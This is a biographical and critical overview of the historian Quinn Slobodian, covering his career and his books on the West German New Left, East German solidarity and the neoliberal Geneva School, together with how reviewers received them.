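# Quinn Slobodian: career and work of a historian of neoliberalism

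## Where did Quinn Slobodian study, and where has he taught?

Quinn Slobodian (born 1978) is a Canadian historian of modern Germany and the world economy. He became known for a history of neoliberal ideas about world order, and has since written about the far right, technology investors and Elon Musk. Many of his readers work outside history departments. The British magazine Prospect named him one of its 25 top thinkers of 2024, and Boston University's *Welcome Quinn Slobodian* quotes the magazine's description of him as a hero to people worried about "the power of unaccountable billionaires".

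In Slobodian's work, neoliberalism means the body of thought, organised from the 1930s and 1940s on, according to which law and the state should protect markets and competition. He studies the members of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market intellectuals founded in 1947 around the economist Friedrich Hayek.

That definition of neoliberalism reflects one side of a debate. Slobodian holds that neoliberals wanted to redirect the state, whereas in everyday use the word often means shrinking the state and leaving the rest to the market. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XX-27*, a set of scholars' responses to his 2018 book, describes the neoliberals' aim as a global economic order that would insulate markets against sovereign states and democratic demands. Slobodian also openly opposes the ideas he studies. In an interview with E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars of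 world politics, he called neoliberalism "a philosophy of surrender" because, in his view, it distances people from the sense that they can change the conditions of their own lives.

### Education

Slobodian was born in Edmonton, Alberta, and spent part of his childhood in Lesotho and about a year in Vanuatu, largely because of his father's work as a doctor, according to Jacobson's New Statesman profile, *Fantasies and fever dreams* (2023). He earned a BA in history from Lewis & Clark College in Oregon in 2000, and credits Andrew Bernstein, a history professor there, with setting him on his path. He was still an undergraduate in 1999, when protesters converged on the World Trade Organization (WTO) conference in nearby Seattle. His later history of neoliberalism ends with the WTO.

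In 2002 he moved to New York University (NYU) for graduate work. His doctoral adviser was Mary (Molly) Nolan, a historian of twentieth-century Germany. Under her supervision he wrote *Radical Empathy* (Slobodian, 2008), about the Third World and the West German New Left of the 1960s, which is also the subject of his first book.

Two other teachers at NYU influenced his later work on neoliberalism more visibly. One was Frederick Cooper, a historian of Africa and of empire. In Spiro's interview *Global Histories of Neoliberalism* (2018), Slobodian said he learned from Cooper that an empire cannot run on outside force alone and needs local elites who do most of its work for their own reasons. Slobodian applied this to the economic policy of the last fifty years. In his account, elites in poorer countries adopted neoliberal policies that served their interests, so a history that describes only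 imposition from Washington or Geneva misses much of what happened.

Slobodian is similarly cautious about linking books to institutions. He told Spiro that he did not want to be read as describing blueprints that went straight from Hayek's pages into reality, and gave intellectual property as an example. Most of the neoliberals he studies were very critical of intellectual property rights, but these rights entered the WTO's rules because drug, software, clothing and entertainment companies lobbied well for them. Cooper's lesson applies less certainly to countries that were deep in debt after 1982 and had to bargain with their creditors. Slobodian conceded this, saying that scholars had decided too quickly how much room those governments had to act and that the period was wide open for research.

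Slobodian disagrees with the work of Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist he studied with and says he admires a lot. Scholars who follow Mitchell hold that "the economy", in the sense of a national total that grows or shrinks, is a fairly recent invention. In the 1930s, new counting techniques made it possible to measure a national economy and then to model it. The economy came to look like a thing with a life of its own, and politicians could invoke it to overrule voters' wishes. It seemed to follow that critical scholars should take the concept apart and show that people had made it.

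Slobodian does not dispute that people invented the economy, but he points out that Hayek also wanted to dismantle it. Hayek considered the belief in an economy that somebody can see and manage one of the great fallacies of the century, and in his Nobel lecture he attacked it as a pretence of knowledge. In Slobodian's account, the people who had invented the economy were mostly Keynesians and social democrats who wanted governments to secure full employment and spread risk. Their project was for experts and hardly a popular one, but it treated economic life as something a government could steer towards social ends. The neoliberals preferred fairly inflexible rules. Slobodian was struck by how few statistics or equations he found in the journals from the years before the WTO was founded.

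A scholar who exposes the economy as a fiction may therefore be closer to Hayek than he or she intended. This argument applies more to the political moral that some readers drew from Mitchell than to Mitchell's history. A premise also isn't wrong just because Hayek shared it, and one can distrust national accounts without wanting to shield trade law from elections. Slobodian concludes that the left should stop treating economics as tainted and do some of its own.

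Judging by what he has said since, politics outside the seminar room mattered at least as much. The United States invaded Iraq in his first year at NYU. He told Jacobson that the opposition to the war was invigorating, that it gave work at the university a sense of urgency, and that it was "hugely formative for my own politics". He said he had never believed in the benevolence of American institutions, but had not expected them to be so bold and reckless. Jacobson adds that union militancy on campus was rising at the same time, and traces the mood of the dissertation to both. Slobodian gave E-International Relations a gloomier account, in which his first book came out of anger and a sense of futility because a broad movement in the streets had so little influence on the people who decided on the war. In both recollections, given some twenty years later, he dates his political education to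 the war.

### Wellesley College, 2008 to 2023

Slobodian joined Wellesley, a liberal arts college near Boston, in 2008. The first course he proposed there was called "World Economic Orders, 1918-2008". A few weeks later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and set off the global financial crisis, and he jokes that he has never had to change the title. So he was already thinking about the world economy well before his first book, on student protest, came out in 2012. His other courses at Wellesley covered gender and sexuality, cities, and modern Europe's place in world history.

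The crash made the history of capitalism a livelier field, and the 2011 Occupy protests against banks and inequality made it livelier for Slobodian personally. He was a visiting fellow at Harvard that year and went to see the encampment in Harvard Yard. Slobodian, who has no economics degree, told Jacobson that Occupy, though now remembered as a failed attempt at self-organisation, had established that people without economics degrees could talk about debt. For historians, it meant that "you don't have to operate out of economics departments to write economic history".

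Slobodian's next fellowship led to the change of subject. He was a postdoctoral fellow of the Volkswagen and Mellon foundations at the Dahlem Humanities Center of the Freie Universität (Free University) in Berlin from September 2013 to August 2014. His project, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Quinn Slobodian*, was titled "The Discipline of the World Economy: Émigrés against the Global New Deal, 1936-1980". It sought the origins of neoliberalism in a mid-century effort to contain the demands of decolonisation and development, which threatened what the project description calls the world's racialised division of labour. In a paper for a conference in Pisa, Slobodian described the book he was writing as a "secret neoliberal history of the twentieth century". He meant that the history was overlooked, not hidden, since most of his material came from academic presses and journals. In his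 account, decolonisation happens in 1919 and the Cold War matters less than the war against the Global New Deal. The book became *Globalists: The End of Empire and the Birth of Neoliberalism* (2018).

Wellesley had meanwhile made him an associate professor, in 2015 according to *Quinn Slobodian*, a page by his Mexican publisher, Herder. He spent the academic year 2017-18 back at Harvard, at the Weatherhead Initiative on Global History, with a Burkhardt fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies. According to Wellesley College's *Two Wellesley Professors Named 2018 Frederick Burkhardt Residential Fellows* (2018), these fellowships fund a year in residence elsewhere for about 20 recently tenured scholars in the humanities and social sciences each year. *Globalists* appeared during his year at Harvard. According to a notice for one of his talks from the Watson Institute (2018),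 a centre for international affairs at Brown University, the manuscript was already complete, and the Burkhardt fellowship and an award from the National Endowment for the Humanities both supported a new project on the rise of international economic law. He also worked with the filmmaker Ryan S. Jeffery on a film, *The Walls of the WTO*, which opened at the Jewish Museum in Hohenems, Austria, in April 2018. His next book, published in 2023, was on a different subject, the special economic zones and tax havens that market radicals admire.

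From 2020 to 2024 he co-edited the journal *Contemporary European History*. Wellesley gave him a named chair, the Marion Butler McLean professorship in the history of ideas, in 2021 by some accounts and 2022 by others. Weird Economies' *Quinn Slobodian*, a biographical note from 2022, calls him McLean Associate Professor. The Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics' *Quinn Slobodian*, published shortly before his 2023 book, calls him McLean Professor. Most likely he received the chair in 2021 and became a full professor in 2022.

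He spent much of 2022 away from Wellesley. In the spring he was visiting associate professor of international and public affairs at Brown. In the autumn he held a small research award at Harvard Business School, the Thomas K. McCraw Fellowship in U.S. Business History. The fellowship provides a $7,000 stipend and requires at least two months in residence, work in the archives of Baker Library or other Boston-area libraries, and a seminar paper, according to Harvard Business School's *The Thomas K. McCraw Fellowship in U.S. Business History*. By then he was also an associate fellow of Chatham House, the British think tank on international affairs, but he no longer holds that position.

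Slobodian started the History and Political Economy Project with Christy Thornton, a sociologist then at Johns Hopkins University. It funds early-career scholars and gives them a place to meet. They modelled it on Law and Political Economy, a similar movement among legal scholars. Slobodian told E-International Relations that the work it supports includes intellectual histories of nearly forgotten thinkers from the Global South, a study of sexuality and gender in welfare reform, and research on how large asset managers operate across borders. Its 2024 conference brought together eleven grantees, with papers on subjects from bank privatisation to labour politics at ports, according to Boston University's *Nolan Awarded Prestigious New Directions Fellowship for Cross-Disciplinary Research*. He and Thornton still direct the project, which is probably his most direct influence on what other historians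 choose to study.

### Boston University, since 2024

In January 2024 Slobodian became professor of international history at Boston University's Frederick S. Pardee School of Global Studies, which trains students of international relations. He also belongs to the core faculty of the university's Global Economic Governance Initiative. The school's welcome gives no reason for his move. Shortly before it, he told E-International Relations that student numbers and new tenure-track posts in history were declining, and that historians were "compelled to find new arenas of engagement". The remark fits his move to the Pardee School, but he was explaining why historians now work with neighbouring disciplines, not his own decision. He tells students of international relations to remember history, because he finds their field amazingly presentist, and the rest of the world, because he thinks American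 international relations developed as advice to a hegemon.

Slobodian has written or edited eight books, although his current Boston University profile, *Quinn Slobodian*, gives the total as seven. He wrote *Foreign Front* (2012), *Globalists* (2018), *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) and *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), and co-wrote *Muskism* (2026) with the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. He edited *Comrades of Color* (2015), on East Germany in the Cold War world, and co-edited *Nine Lives of Neoliberalism* (2020) and *Market Civilizations* (2022). An older Boston University biography already gave the total as seven when *Hayek's Bastards* was still forthcoming, so somebody seems to have added *Muskism* to the text without updating the count.

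He was a visiting professor at Roma Tre University in Rome in 2024. On 15 April 2025, the day *Hayek's Bastards* came out, the Guggenheim Foundation named him a 2025-26 fellow in intellectual and cultural history, one of 198 chosen from nearly 3,500 applicants. The fellowship supports the start of a book on the idea of human nature. According to Lewis & Clark College's *Historian Named a 2025 Guggenheim Fellow* (2025), the book examines how the social and natural sciences of the postwar decades came to understand humans as a kind of animal. Slobodian called that idea "the backdrop for much of the politics of the present" in Boston University's *Guggenheim Fellowships Awarded to Six BU Researchers and Scholars* (2025). The subject is closely related to that of *Hayek's Bastards*, which describes a politics based largely on claims about a hardwired human nature. He said he accepted the award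 with mixed feelings, thinking of the people whose research had lost its funding, and suggested that future grants might also consider who needs the money most.

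## What did his doctoral research and first book, "Foreign Front", find?

Slobodian first planned to write his dissertation about capitalism, specifically West Germany's political foundations, rather than student protest. Each of the main parties has a foundation. The Adenauer Foundation is close to the Christian Democrats, the Ebert Foundation to the Social Democrats and the Naumann Foundation to the liberals. The federal government funds them but keeps them at arm's length, which lets the parties run what Slobodian, in his interview with Spiro, called a sort of parallel foreign policy.

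He wanted to follow the foundations into the countries where they worked during decolonisation and compare the kinds of capitalism they promoted. In Chile, his example, the Adenauer Foundation supported the Christian Democrats and a Christian, solidarity-minded version of capitalism, the Ebert Foundation promoted a competing party, and the Naumann Foundation cooperated with a party of big business and large landowners. Historians of development were then describing the 1950s and 1960s as the age of a single model, American modernisation theory, in which poor countries pass through the same stages of growth as rich ones. Slobodian thought the West German case would contradict this account, because the West Germans' "social market economy" put more weight on competition and was more hostile to trade unions.

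The plan failed because the foundations have no obligation to open their archives. While trying to get around this, he kept coming across Iranian and Arab students demonstrating in West Germany in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He didn't know what they were doing there, because the usual accounts of the period left them out. So he switched from studying Germans overseas to studying non-Germans in Germany. This research became his 2008 dissertation and then *Foreign Front* (Duke University Press, 2012).

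### The argument of "Foreign Front"

Slobodian found that students from Africa, Asia and Latin America, who arrived in West Germany in large numbers in the early 1960s, organised against dictators and colonial rulers in their home countries and persuaded West German students to join them. This reverses the usual story, in which the West German New Left, the student-based radical left of the 1960s, discovered the Third World. He told Spiro that his book was about "Third World actors discovering Germans as a political resource".

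This changes the account of when and where the movement began. According to Hübler's *Quinn Slobodian, Foreign Front* (2013), the historian Wolfgang Kraushaar traces it to the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley in 1964, and the historian Martin Klimke emphasises what West Germans learned from American activists. Slobodian starts in early 1961, with protests in many countries against the murder of Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first prime minister. Demonstrators in West Germany also protested that year against the closing of Tehran University, and foreign students held sit-ins at embassies on behalf of imprisoned and expelled classmates. Slobodian also objects to scholars who divide the activists into good ones who campaigned for human rights and misguided ones who took up Third World revolution. Jeremy Varon, one of the scholars he criticises for this, nonetheless praised the book as bold and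 exciting.

One benefit of the alliance for the foreign students was legal protection. Their governments often asked the West German authorities to silence or deport the most outspoken of them. Garver (2012), in a review of *Foreign Front*, notes that German students helped them use the free press and defend themselves against reprisals, and that together they usually succeeded, as in the cases of the Iranians Bahman Nirumand and Ahmad Taheri. They failed to save the Nigerian medical student Obi Ifeobu. The courts mostly upheld foreigners' right to protest.

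South Africa was one of the first causes. Neville Alexander completed a doctorate in German literature in West Germany, then went home to join the struggle against apartheid and spent ten years in prison on Robben Island for it. According to Africa Is a Country's *When Germany had its own #RhodesMustFall moment* (2015), German students raised more than 40,000 marks for his legal fees. They had studied with him, and this kind of personal tie is what Slobodian means by collaboration.

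### From Tshombe to the Shah

Moïse Tshombe visited West Germany in December 1964 as the Congo's prime minister. He had earlier led the secession of Katanga, the country's mineral-rich province, and his opponents held him responsible for Lumumba's death. The student leaders Rudi Dutschke and Bernd Rabehl had by then developed a theory of direct action and open confrontation with the state, in an atmosphere that Hübler attributes to collaboration among activists from several countries. Protesters first tried these tactics against Tshombe. Dutschke's wing, the antiauthoritarians, considered the protest a success and a reason to put action before theory. This dismayed the movement's traditionalists, who were trying to build coalitions.

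If that account is right, the confrontational style that people associate with 1968 first appeared in West Germany at a protest about the Congo. It is harder to say how much of the style came from foreign students and how much from Dutschke and Rabehl.

African students plainly led a protest less than two years later, against the Italian documentary *Africa Addio*. The film portrayed Africa as destroying itself after decolonisation and showed white mercenaries in Tshombe's service executing a Congolese boy. According to Koepsell and Bowersox's *African Students storm a West Berlin cinema in a protest action (1966)*, about fifty Black and white students stormed the premiere at the Astor cinema in West Berlin on 2 August 1966. They slashed seats and smeared the screen with paint. Adekunle Ajala, the 28-year-old Nigerian chair of the African Student Union, stood in front of the screen with his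 arms spread and closed the curtain. Several hundred more protesters and 295 police officers were outside. The protests went on for days and led to 43 arrests, and the Astor dropped the film after nine heavily interrupted screenings. Slobodian calls this "the most prominent public political action by African students" of the 1960s.

The Vietnam protests differed in that few Vietnamese studied in West Germany and none of them led the campaign. Hübler reports that from 1964 on, West German activists increasingly talked about structures of oppression rather than oppressed people, and began to look down on solidarity based on personal acquaintance. Contact with foreign activists declined rapidly. The cinema protest and the decade's most famous demonstration both show that the decline was uneven.

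On 2 June 1967 the Shah of Iran visited West Berlin. Iranian dissidents had been organising against his rule since the early 1960s, and their contacts with German students helped bring thousands of people into the streets. That evening a policeman shot and killed Benno Ohnesorg, a West German student. Nirumand was important to the protests because he connected repression in Iran with something citizens of richer countries could do about it, which was to deny legitimacy to governments like the Shah's.

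The Iranian students mourned Ohnesorg alongside their own dead, as another victim of a struggle that had already killed people in prisons and at demonstrations. Radical West German students saw him as the first victim of a new German fascism and themselves as a persecuted minority, and his death became part of a national quarrel with their parents' generation. Slobodian writes that the German movement after 2 June looks "oddly severed from its international context". He called the chapter "The Missing Bodies of June 2", presumably with the Iranians in mind.

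In the next chapter he examines what he calls corpse polemics, the New Left's use of pictures of the dead. Foreign students had shown such pictures in the early 1960s to explain what was happening in their countries. During the Vietnam protests, West Germans used them to rouse themselves, without foreign students there to explain them, and after Ohnesorg's death they used them to shock the public. Some activists set pictures of Third World corpses beside European nudes to promote sexual liberation, which provoked feminist criticism. In 1968 and 1969, the filmmaker Harun Farocki instead left out the bodies and filmed the mundane work that leads to such deaths.

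By then many radicals had adopted Mao's Cultural Revolution as their own. Slobodian writes in *Reading Mao's Little Red Book in Divided Germany* that West Germans bought more than 100,000 copies of Mao's quotations in 1967 and could choose among three editions, one of them translated by students of Chinese. Some activists dressed in the Chinese style and declared themselves "Chinese", although they had no direct contact with Chinese communists. Much of *Foreign Front* is therefore about how the early collaboration faded.

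### The question about Iraq

Slobodian found the foreign students because of the closed archives, but he has given another reason why they mattered to him. The American protests of 2003 against the invasion of Iraq had shaped his politics at NYU, yet they had hardly any ties with Iraqis. He told Jacobson that he wrote the book with this "missing solidarity" in mind, meaning the lack of a bond between American anti-war marchers and intellectuals living under attack in Iraq. He wanted to know what had changed since the 1960s, when people were less connected but seemed better able to practise politics across borders.

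He also told Jacobson that the engagement of the 1960s, especially over Vietnam, had been much deeper than anything he saw in 2003. His own findings only partly support this. The Vietnam protesters may well have been more committed, but Vietnam was also the cause for which West Germans had the fewest partners from the country concerned. The American marchers of 2003 closely resemble the Vietnam protesters in *Foreign Front* in that respect. The protests over the Shah's visit make a better contrast with 2003, because Iranians in West Germany took part and had been organising for years.

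### What reviewers praised and disputed

Reviewers mostly welcomed the book, and many said it restored foreign students to a history that had left them out. Dorothee Weitbrecht wrote, in a review that Duke University Press quotes, that Slobodian proves the decisive role of migrants from the Third World in mobilising the movement. William Glenn Gray found some of the book's freshest moments outside the student movement, where Slobodian shows how distant conflicts endangered civil peace in Germany. The press also quotes Julia Sittmann, who called the book a welcome corrective, though her full review is more critical.

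Sittmann, reviewing *Foreign Front* for H-Soz-Kult, doubts the evidence for close personal collaboration. Slobodian describes the Chilean Gaston Salvatore as Dutschke's closest non-German collaborator in the late 1960s, but Sittmann found only an anecdote as proof of his importance to Dutschke's thought. Salvatore came to translate a speech by Che Guevara, was disgusted by the state of Dutschke's flat, and washed the mouldy dishes with the text wedged behind the tap. Sittmann also found few cases in which Slobodian documents an exchange of ideas or tactics. He mentions a Nigerian student at a march against the Vietnam War, for instance, but does not say how the student came to be there or what the march was like for him.

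Hübler reads the same friendship differently and accepts that Salvatore was a crucial partner who helped New Left texts travel between languages. Sittmann's objection seems stronger on the question of Dutschke's thinking, since carrying and translating texts is not the same as shaping someone's ideas. She adds that the lack of evidence is probably due to gaps in the archives. Foreign students left a trace if they wrote a tract, got arrested or said something that Dutschke recalled in his memoirs, and most of them did none of these things. But Slobodian's claim that foreign students started protests and drew Germans into them doesn't depend on their influence on Dutschke. It rests on the demonstrations of 1961, the cinema protest and the long Iranian campaign before the Shah's visit, which Sittmann does not dispute.

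Sittmann's other objection is to Slobodian's use of theory. Slobodian rejects the view that the Third World was only a "projection screen" for the wishes of West German radicals. He blames that view on the legacy of Edward Said's *Orientalism*, a study of how Western writers constructed an inferior East, and argues that it separates the West from the rest of the world even though activists from both shared a language of human rights and political freedom. Sittmann calls this reading of Said idiosyncratic and points out that Slobodian's own chapter on the Cultural Revolution, which she admires, describes a very pure form of projection. She is right about the chapter, but the contradiction shrinks if one reads the book, as Hübler does, as a sequence in which collaboration came first and projection later.

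Hübler also wanted more on university education in West Germany. Slobodian treats the rethinking of university education as a common feature of student movements around the world, but says almost nothing about West German professors, lectures or seminars.

The historian Timothy Brown reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. His 2013 history of the West German revolt, as summarised in Northeastern University's *West Germany in the Global Sixties*, lists the presence of Third World students among the revolt's causes, alongside imported pop culture and new political doctrines. Brown's list is a useful check on Slobodian, because one group need not have started a movement that had several causes.

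### "Comrades of Color" and East Germany

The students in *Foreign Front* could use newspapers and courts against their own governments, but students in East Germany could not. The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) there made solidarity with the non-white world official policy and tried to suppress protests that conflicted with its own line. *Agents of Dissent*, an article on African student organisations in East Germany, draws this contrast and relies on Slobodian for the West German side.

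*Comrades of Color* (2015), Slobodian's second book on Germany, is an edited volume about that official solidarity and what became of it in daily life. East German children sent telegrams to the American communist Angela Davis in prison, and workers gave part of their wages for Vietnam and Angola. The state also taught that socialism had abolished racism. In his *Introduction*, Slobodian asks how race worked in a society that had "decreed racism out of existence", and how to reconcile official anti-racism with the wave of racist violence in the former East after 1989.

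The contributors found many of what he calls frictions of solidarity. In the 1950s, East German planners rebuilding the North Korean city of Hamhung wanted modernist Bauhaus housing, and argued with Koreans over beds, heaters and light switches. Sara Pugach quotes a university administrator who privately told a colleague that he believed Black men were promiscuous, but that one could not admit this in public. In a 1966 letter, the South African writer Bloke Modisane compared his access to scarce luxuries in East Berlin to that of a white man in Johannesburg. Even Davis caused trouble, because she refused to treat race as a solved problem and the SED worried about "black racism". At a school that East Germany built for young Mozambicans in 1981, far-right Germans attacked the students and told them threateningly what would have happened to them under Hitler.

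Slobodian wrote the opening chapter, *Socialist Chromatism*, about how East Germans redefined and depicted race after 1945. In another chapter, he describes a documentary that East German and Chinese filmmakers planned together in the late 1950s. They never finished it because relations between the two countries deteriorated, and it survives only in drafts and records of heated conversations.

The volume extends *Foreign Front* by again treating foreigners as people with plans of their own. Some of them played the two German states against each other, getting training and aid first from one and then from the other, so Germans were again a resource for them. In East Germany, prejudices often survived even though people from different countries worked, studied and slept together. This complicates the first book, in which solidarity weakened as personal contact declined, and from which a reader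 could easily conclude that more contact would have saved it. Contact seems to have helped most where foreigners were free to make demands of their hosts.

The collection's introduction also echoes the dissertation Slobodian gave up, in which he had wanted to compare varieties of capitalism. He writes there about "varieties of world socialism", and he thought the literature on them was still thin. Gray called the collection by far the most creative book in English on East German foreign relations, and a reviewer for Connections names it as a forerunner of a later volume on East Germany and Africa.

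By 2015 Slobodian was already completing *Globalists*, and a protest in 1964 connects that book's subject to that of *Foreign Front*. The economist Wilhelm Röpke, who features prominently in *Globalists*, gave a talk at the University of Zurich defending white rule in South Africa, and foreign students gathered outside to protest. Africa Is a Country points out that histories of the 1960s largely leave out the African protesters, while Röpke still receives routine praise.

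## What does "Globalists" argue, and how was it received?

In *Globalists* (Harvard University Press, 2018), Slobodian follows a group of economists and lawyers, including Röpke, from the 1920s to the 1980s. He calls them the Geneva School. The older members included Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Gottfried Haberler, Lionel Robbins and Michael Heilperin. Several younger members worked in Geneva for the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO. The group wanted international law to protect the world market from national governments and their voters, an aim Slobodian calls encasement.

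Earlier histories of neoliberalism usually moved quickly from Europe in the 1930s to the University of Chicago, then to Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Slobodian focuses mostly on central Europe and Geneva, and stops before Reagan and Thatcher become important. This lets him concentrate on what neoliberals feared would happen to property and trade as empires broke up.

### From Vienna to Geneva

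The Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918, had held many nationalities together in one market. Its successor states put up tariffs against each other, and universal suffrage gave workers a say over taxes and property. Mises watched this from the Vienna Chamber of Commerce. In 1921 he hired Hayek to work on Austria's war reparations, according to the London Review of Books' review of *Globalists*. In the IMF's *From Vienna to the WTO* (2018), the historian Harold James enjoyed Slobodian's details about how people pictured the problem, such as a model of Europe with wooden walls for its tariffs, built by the British member of parliament Clive Morrison-Bell.

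Slobodian thinks Mises's life explains much of his politics. Mises was a Jew from Galicia who grew up speaking Polish and German, and he had no obvious place in the politics of any one nation. Slobodian told Spiro that this led Mises, a liberal, to defend an empire. Mises particularly liked the Habsburg state's small grants to separate schools for each nationality. He believed, naively in Slobodian's view, that nationalities needed little more than this to be content.

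Hayek called the general principle double government. Each nation would have a government for its culture, and a federation above them would keep trade and money moving freely. Mises designed an Eastern Democratic Union for the former Habsburg and Ottoman lands on this principle. In a 1939 article on federation, Hayek asked whether a Swedish worker would pay more for oranges to help a Californian grower. He expected not, so he thought a federation would rarely agree on tariffs or subsidies. In *From neoliberal globalism to neoliberal nationalism*, an interview with Slobodian, Brandes (2019) cites a reading of this passage that says the plan depends on people feeling no solidarity across borders, and Slobodian agreed with it.

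### States, property and encasement

Slobodian takes his main pair of concepts from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazi regime. Schmitt distinguished *imperium*, the world of states with borders, from *dominium*, the world of property, in which people own things scattered across the earth. The two worlds overlap. A copper mine in Chilean territory, for example, may have shareholders who live in London. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt described the separation of these worlds as a harmful result of nineteenth-century liberalism, because it limited what a sovereign nation could do. Röpke reviewed the book and approved of the separation, which he thought states had a duty to maintain.

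This duty is close to what the ordoliberals, the German branch of neoliberalism centered on Freiburg, called an economic constitution. Franz Böhm, who helped develop the idea, meant a basic decision about what kind of market order a society has, which a strong state then upholds against interest groups and voters. The English term misleadingly suggests a document, but Böhm took little interest in the text of West Germany's constitution. He and his colleague Walter Eucken borrowed some of this language from Schmitt in the 1930s. Slobodian considers his own contribution to be showing how neoliberals extended the idea from one country to the world after the Second World War.

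Encasement puts this into practice. The economic historian Karl Polanyi had described free markets as "disembedded", or separated from society, and many critics of neoliberalism follow him. Slobodian objects that neoliberals never expected a market to survive without laws and institutions around it. One example is the investment treaties they promoted with the International Chamber of Commerce. Chile's parliament can still vote to nationalise the mine, but under such a treaty the owners can demand compensation before a tribunal that parliament does not control.

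Slobodian told Spiro that the book undermines two common beliefs about neoliberals. One is that they oppose the state. In *Tapping into the unrealized futures of the past*, an interview with Roufos, he countered this belief by recalling the 1938 Paris meeting where they coined the word neoliberalism. The participants concluded that untamed capitalism would provoke the masses to overthrow it, so capitalism needed a strong state. Hayek later wrote several books on how to design one.

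Slobodian also disputes the common view that neoliberals prize individual will. He argues that for Hayek, individuals are free only insofar as they submit to competition and let the market determine what is worth doing. This claim is more contentious than the one about the state. An admirer of Hayek could answer that people who adjust to prices still choose their own aims, and that a planner would leave them less choice. But Slobodian is right that Hayek cared more about the economic order as a whole than his popular image suggests.

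### Why Hayek preferred rules to experts

In the 1920s and early 1930s the future neoliberals were keen collectors of statistics. Hayek, Haberler and others studied business cycles and contributed to the League of Nations' first surveys of the world economy. Hayek did not reject the idea that anyone can see the economy until the later 1930s, after governments had begun using such figures for planning.

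Hayek starts from the knowledge that people have of their own circumstances, such as a farmer's knowledge of a field. No office can collect all of it, and much of it is out of date before anyone could write it down. Prices convey the relevant part. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why. An expert who tries to steer the whole economy therefore acts without the necessary knowledge and distorts the prices on which everyone else relies. On this view, governments should follow fixed, general rules rather than aim at particular results, so that people can trust prices.

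The argument is also politically useful because it removes the grounds for redistribution. If nobody can see the economy, nobody can call its results unfair and calculate a correction. Slobodian reads Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture as a direct reply to *The Limits to Growth*, a Club of Rome report that modelled the planet's resources. He adds that Hayek would have distrusted even the usual defence of globalisation, that it raises average incomes, because that defence also relies on aggregate figures. In his later work, Hayek judged capitalism by the number of human lives it sustains.

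### The path to the World Trade Organization

The chapters of *Globalists* are named after worlds, from "A World of Walls" to "A World of Signals", and several chapters describe plans that failed or divided the school. In the 1940s Heilperin fought a proposed International Trade Organization because it would have given each country one vote. The neoliberals also disliked the United Nations because every newly independent state added a vote.

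The neoliberals disagreed about southern Africa in the 1960s. Röpke defended white rule on racial grounds. The economist William H. Hutt publicly denounced apartheid but wanted a weighted franchise, in which some people's votes would count for more. Hayek preferred to limit what any elected government could do. Slobodian concluded that most neoliberals saw "a world of rules, not a world of races".

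They had also disagreed about the European Economic Community, founded in 1957. Younger neoliberals saw it as a working economic constitution, because its members gave up part of their economic sovereignty. Röpke, Haberler and Heilperin thought it protectionist, because it favoured goods from its members' colonies over those of other poor countries. Haberler criticised this in a 1958 report for GATT, and in May 1959 fifteen African, Asian, Caribbean and Latin American countries used his argument to demand better access to European markets. This is one of Slobodian's best examples of people using a neoliberal idea for their own purposes.

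In 1974 the poorer countries won a United Nations vote for a New International Economic Order. They wanted control over their natural resources, regulation of multinational companies and trade rules that favoured them. Hayek's followers at GATT, including Jan Tumlir, Frieder Roessler and Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, saw this as an attack on the price system. They looked to European law, which could override member states, as a model for world trade. The WTO opened in 1995 with a binding procedure for settling disputes and a body to hear appeals. Its building in Geneva is named after William Rappard, who had brought Mises, Röpke and others to the city before the war. Slobodian also made a film about the organisation, *The Walls of the WTO*.

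### Intellectual property as a test case

This account could be criticized for linking Hayek's circle too directly to the WTO. Intellectual property is a good test, because the WTO adopted rules that many neoliberals disliked. Slobodian examined those rules in a chapter of *Nine Lives of Neoliberalism* (2020), a collection he edited with Plehwe and Mirowski.

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 as the first globally enforceable law on patents and copyrights. Critics commonly call it neoliberal. In an essay for the economics website ProMarket, Slobodian quotes Philip Mirowski, one of his co-editors on *Nine Lives*, who counted stronger intellectual property among neoliberalism's "stunning success stories".

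Hayek had said nearly the opposite at the founding meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society in 1947. He warned that treating ideas like material property had done much to encourage monopoly, and he thought progress depended on knowledge becoming free to everyone once it was discovered. Fritz Machlup, another founding member, questioned the value of patents before a congressional subcommittee in 1958. He later argued that knowledge is the purest kind of public good, because another person can use it at no extra cost. Milton Friedman, James Buchanan and Ronald Coase signed a court brief against a 1998 American law that extended copyright.

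Neoliberals disagreed about patents. The legal scholar Richard Posner and others in law and economics came to support them on practical grounds, concluding that they encourage invention. This has been the more common neoliberal position for several decades, though Posner suggested that America has too many patents. So by the time of TRIPS, a government could find respectable free-market arguments for and against patents.

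Companies decided the matter. According to *Private Power, Public Law*, a book on the politics of the agreement, twelve chief executives from the drug, entertainment and software industries formed an Intellectual Property Committee and built international support for the agreement. The American economy had come to depend more on goods that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so the executives' interests are easy to explain without Hayek.

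Slobodian answers the objection by denying that he was describing blueprints. He also told Spiro that ideas often gain influence for reasons their authors did not foresee. Some political economists had already explained the WTO by the power of business, and he thought they were basically right but lacked a history of the ideas. The patents case refutes the crude version of the charge, but it also limits what he can claim for the Geneva School, whose members can hardly take credit for one of the WTO's most important agreements. They seem to have influenced the WTO's form, a set of binding rules above national governments, more than the content that companies and governments put into it.

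He has since described this as a wider problem for historians. In *Writing the History of Neoliberalism* (2026), written with Lal and colleagues, he notes that critical historians now ask how neoliberal arrangements grew out of intentions that were not neoliberal.

### The H-Diplo debate

Four scholars discussed the book in Steinmetz-Jenkins, Getachew and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XX-27* (2019), and Slobodian answered them. All four admired it, but the historian Janek Wasserman doubted whether the Geneva School had existed. He argued that Hayek had little connection with Geneva, that Mises had formed his main ideas before he moved there in 1934, and that some of the later members seemed to qualify only because they thought like Hayek. Wasserman would have put Vienna at the centre.

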